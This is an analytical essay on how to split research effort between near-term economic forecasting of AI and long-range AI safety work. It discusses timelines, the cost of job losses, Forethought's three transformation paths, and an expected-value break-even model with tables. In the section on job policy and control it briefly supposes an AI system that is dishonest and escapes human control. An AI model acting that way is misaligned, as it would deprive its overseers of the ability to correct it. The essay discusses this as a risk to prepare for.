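In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. She objects that they are answering the wrong question, because AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Second Thoughts gives two replies that bear more directly on economic forecasts. AI might adapt itself to a workplace instead of waiting for the workplace to adapt, and firms that adopt it quickly could drive out those that don't.

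The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI could far outdo people at relatively few mental tasks, and AI's recent mathematical proofs count against that view. But Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify, such as proofs, and its performance on open-ended work. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

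Second Thoughts reduces the normal-technology view to a prediction that there is no fast route to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge even when AI makes it tempting not to. Economic data can help test the prediction, but the choice is up to companies and governments.

### The size of the possible losses

People who would put economic forecasts second usually begin with how much harm AI could do. Longtermists, who consider improving the distant future a key moral priority, often call AI the leading threat to human survival this century. A 1% chance of an event that killed everyone would mean about 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. By comparison, the estimated loss from rapid AI progress in the economists' survey was about 10 million American jobs.

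The argument for prioritizing alignment doesn't depend on an exact timeline. One commenter on Brundage's essay thought a 10% chance of AGI this century was enough to put alignment at or near the top of anyone's list of priorities, and cared much less whether the chance by 2050 was one third or two thirds.

Priorities also depend on how much difference the next piece of work would make. If a safety programme reduced that 1% risk by a hundredth of its size, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation. But nobody can measure whether a programme achieves a hundredth, a ten-thousandth or nothing. Scepticism about such research often comes from doubts about whether anyone can work productively on advanced AI, according to *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*.

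Another reply disputes the 1%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments that AI threatens human survival are weak, other causes become relatively more attractive, including poverty, global health, climate change and AI's immediate harms. Someone who stops worrying about extinction might therefore fund malaria treatment before labour-market forecasts.

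### Lead time

Safety research takes years, and economic statistics might not give that much warning. Ord expects the uncertainty about timelines to last until the events happen, when only the bluntest responses will remain. Someone who started a PhD in AI safety when GDP growth accelerated would probably finish too late.

The argument has become stronger as timelines to advanced AI have shortened. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes the old debate between people who wanted to prepare because AGI might be only a couple of decades away and people who thought it was much further off and preparation was a waste of time. According to Ord, many people with long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which is about as long as it takes to build a research field.

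All this is a good reason to start safety research without waiting for statistics, but a weak reason not to forecast the economy, because the two compete only for people and money. Safety projects may also finish too late. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

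Forethought raises the possibility that once AI can do research, a huge amount of AI labour will go into the same questions safety researchers work on. Human work on later problems could then matter little, and the most valuable safety research would be whatever people need before AI reaches that point.

### Small numbers and complacent ministers

A forecast that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to growth could persuade a government that AI is a minor issue. Toby Ord thinks many ministers who hear that experts disagree will believe whichever timeline they prefer, like a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A single small number makes the risk easier to dismiss. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists 14 common mistakes, including using the point estimate and discarding the error bars.

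Economic size is also a bad measure of danger. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an AI with powerful biological capabilities and no other special ability could help an expert develop a new weapon. Sales of such a system might be far too small to notice in GDP.

Alarming forecasts can make people complacent too. Ord observes that academics may mean a named year as a median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard about the scenario *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. Kokotajlo, who led the project, has a much broader forecast, with a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

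Both kinds of forecast should present the unlikely outcomes beside the central one. A minister who hears that the surveyed economists' central forecast is 2.5% growth should also hear that they gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

### Work that other people already do

Extra effort usually achieves the most on neglected problems, and near-term economics no longer looks neglected. CBO and the OBR have included AI in their forecasts, and Federal Reserve staff write AI scenarios. Forethought accepts that safety work could have outsized influence if superintelligence arrives with little warning, because few other people would be preparing for that.

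This is a strong argument against a safety organisation producing its own GDP forecast. It is a weaker argument against forecasting the cases that official forecasters leave out, such as the middle case in which AI keeps improving but people still do most of the work. Cunningham found that this case was neglected, and the economists' survey has since filled only part of that gap.

Many treasury economists lack a detailed view of what the next models may be able to do, and safety researchers could provide one. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), Toner wants more arguments between people who follow AI closely and "grizzled doing-stuff-is-hard veterans" who have done practical work, such as building military technology or developing new foods.

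### Job policy and control of AI

Even a perfect job policy wouldn't stop an AI system from escaping human control, because it wouldn't make the system honest. One commenter on Ord's essay complains that researchers who work on AI problems other than alignment assume long timelines and almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if timelines were short. The commenter's answer is to pause AI development.

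Forethought gives the best reason to think that job policy and control are connected. If AI transforms the economy before AGI arrives, governments will face AGI in whatever condition the earlier change has left them. Society could be richer, less corrupt and more prepared to invest in safety. It could also have a growing class of unemployed people and small elites making important decisions in secret.

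Handling job losses well should make the better outcome more likely, but nobody knows by how much. It could even make that outcome less likely, because public anger about job losses might make strict limits on AI politically possible.

### Timelines until things get crazy

Toner prefers to ask "how crazy are things going to get, how soon?", which avoids the choice between AGI dates and economic forecasts. In an earlier talk, *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), she left out AGI timelines and the probability of doom because she considered them less productive than technical questions, such as how much AI can improve AI.

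Toner's reason is that AI may stay jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others. It improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and more slowly where nobody knows for years whether a decision was good, as in business strategy. Some jobs also depend on knowledge that is hard to put in a prompt. Toner describes a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown and has to know which guidance is out of date and whom to ask for an exception. If these differences last, the order in which abilities arrive will affect who has power and who is angry, which a single date for AGI doesn't capture.

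"Crazy" is no easier to define than AGI, and Toner accepts that people can measure it in different ways. That works well for forecasters as long as they name the measure, since they then don't have to agree on what counts as AGI. A labour ministry could forecast when unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds will first be three points above its 2026 level without a recession. A safety agency could forecast when AI will run most of a leading lab's experiments without supervision.

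### Which transformation comes first

Forethought asks what AI will transform first and describes three possible paths. The last column of the table adds a judgement of how useful near-term economic forecasts would be on each path.

| Path | What happens | What Forethought would prepare | Value of economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence | Automated safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown | Low |
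| Turbocharged economy | AI speeds up research and many industries before AGI arrives | Rules for AI agents, and ways to keep governments relevant and power balanced | High |
| Epistemics first | AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and plans for large-scale coordination | Moderate, mainly for adoption |

Forethought sees an exclusive focus on AGI as an implicit bet on the silent path. Someone might make that bet because they expect AI to advance too fast for anything else to change first, or because they think safety researchers have the most influence on that path. Forethought finds neither reason very compelling. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, that today's systems already seem close to ones that could change a great deal, and that the measures proposed for the silent path often seem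 underwhelming, though it admits this last judgement is subjective.

Forethought concludes that understanding the early transformations would guide action at least as well as understanding timelines. Economic forecasts can help with this even when they are wrong. The turbocharged path becomes more likely if adoption and productivity keep exceeding the forecasts, and the silent path becomes more likely if AI keeps passing harder scientific tests while firms barely change how they work.

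Evidence from late 2026 slightly favours the silent path, since AI has proved famous theorems while only about a quarter of US firms report using it. But Forethought points out that about a billion people use chatbots every week, so AI could spread through workplaces quickly once it is reliable enough.

### A break-even for the next researcher

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests weighing each scenario by its probability and its leverage, meaning how much good a piece of work would do if that scenario came true. An example with invented numbers shows how this could settle the choice between economic and safety work.

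Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives before AI has spread widely through the economy. Suppose that near-term economic work does 1 unit of good if AI spreads first and nothing otherwise. Long-range safety work does 9 units of good if superintelligence comes first and nothing otherwise. The two are equally valuable when

$$9p = 1 - p$$

which gives *p* = 10%. Above 10%, the next researcher should do safety work, and below it, economic work. If safety work did only 3 units of good, the break-even would be 25%, and if it did 99, it would be 1%.

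Each kind of work might also help in the other's scenario. Economic work could give governments staff who understand AI before superintelligence arrives, and safety work could make ordinary AI products more reliable. If *h* is the good that economic work does when superintelligence comes first, and *k* is the good that safety work does when AI spreads first, the break-even becomes

$$p = \frac{1-k}{(1-k) + (9-h)}$$

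| Good that economic work does if superintelligence comes first (*h*) | Break-even if safety work helps only there (*k* = 0) | Break-even if safety work also does half a unit of good when AI spreads first (*k* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 8 | 50% | 33% |

The answer hardly changes if economic work has a small benefit when superintelligence comes first. If safety work has no value when AI spreads first, the break-even reaches 20% only if economic work is more than half as useful as safety work when superintelligence comes first. Any benefit from safety work when AI spreads first lowers the break-even.

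People's estimates of *p* differ much more than the break-evens do. Scott Alexander's figures imply about 64%, assuming that AGI arrives. At that probability, with *k* = 0, economic work would have to do at least 8.4 units of good when superintelligence comes first to be as good a choice as safety work, which is almost as much as safety work does in that case. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might put *p* at 2%, and should then choose economic work in every row of the table.

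The figure of 9 is also open to dispute. According to one reply to Ord's essay, work for short timelines might have high leverage because few people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. But some of that work will come too late. If it does in half of the futures where superintelligence comes first, the 9 falls to 4.5 and the break-even rises from 10% to 18%.

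The break-even applies only to the next researcher, because returns usually fall as a field grows. Suppose that four times as many people achieve twice as much in either kind of work. With *h* and *k* at zero, the best share of all researchers to put on safety is then

$$s = \frac{(9p)^2}{(9p)^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

The share of researchers who should work on something other than near-term economics is 18% if *p* is 5%, 50% if *p* is 10% and 84% if *p* is 20%. Even at 20%, twice the break-even probability, about one researcher in six should work on near-term economics. These shares are for society as a whole, so they include the economists already studying AI at treasuries, central banks and universities. A safety organisation may find that those economists are already enough to cover near-term work, while a labour ministry with nobody who follows AI probably still needs to hire someone.
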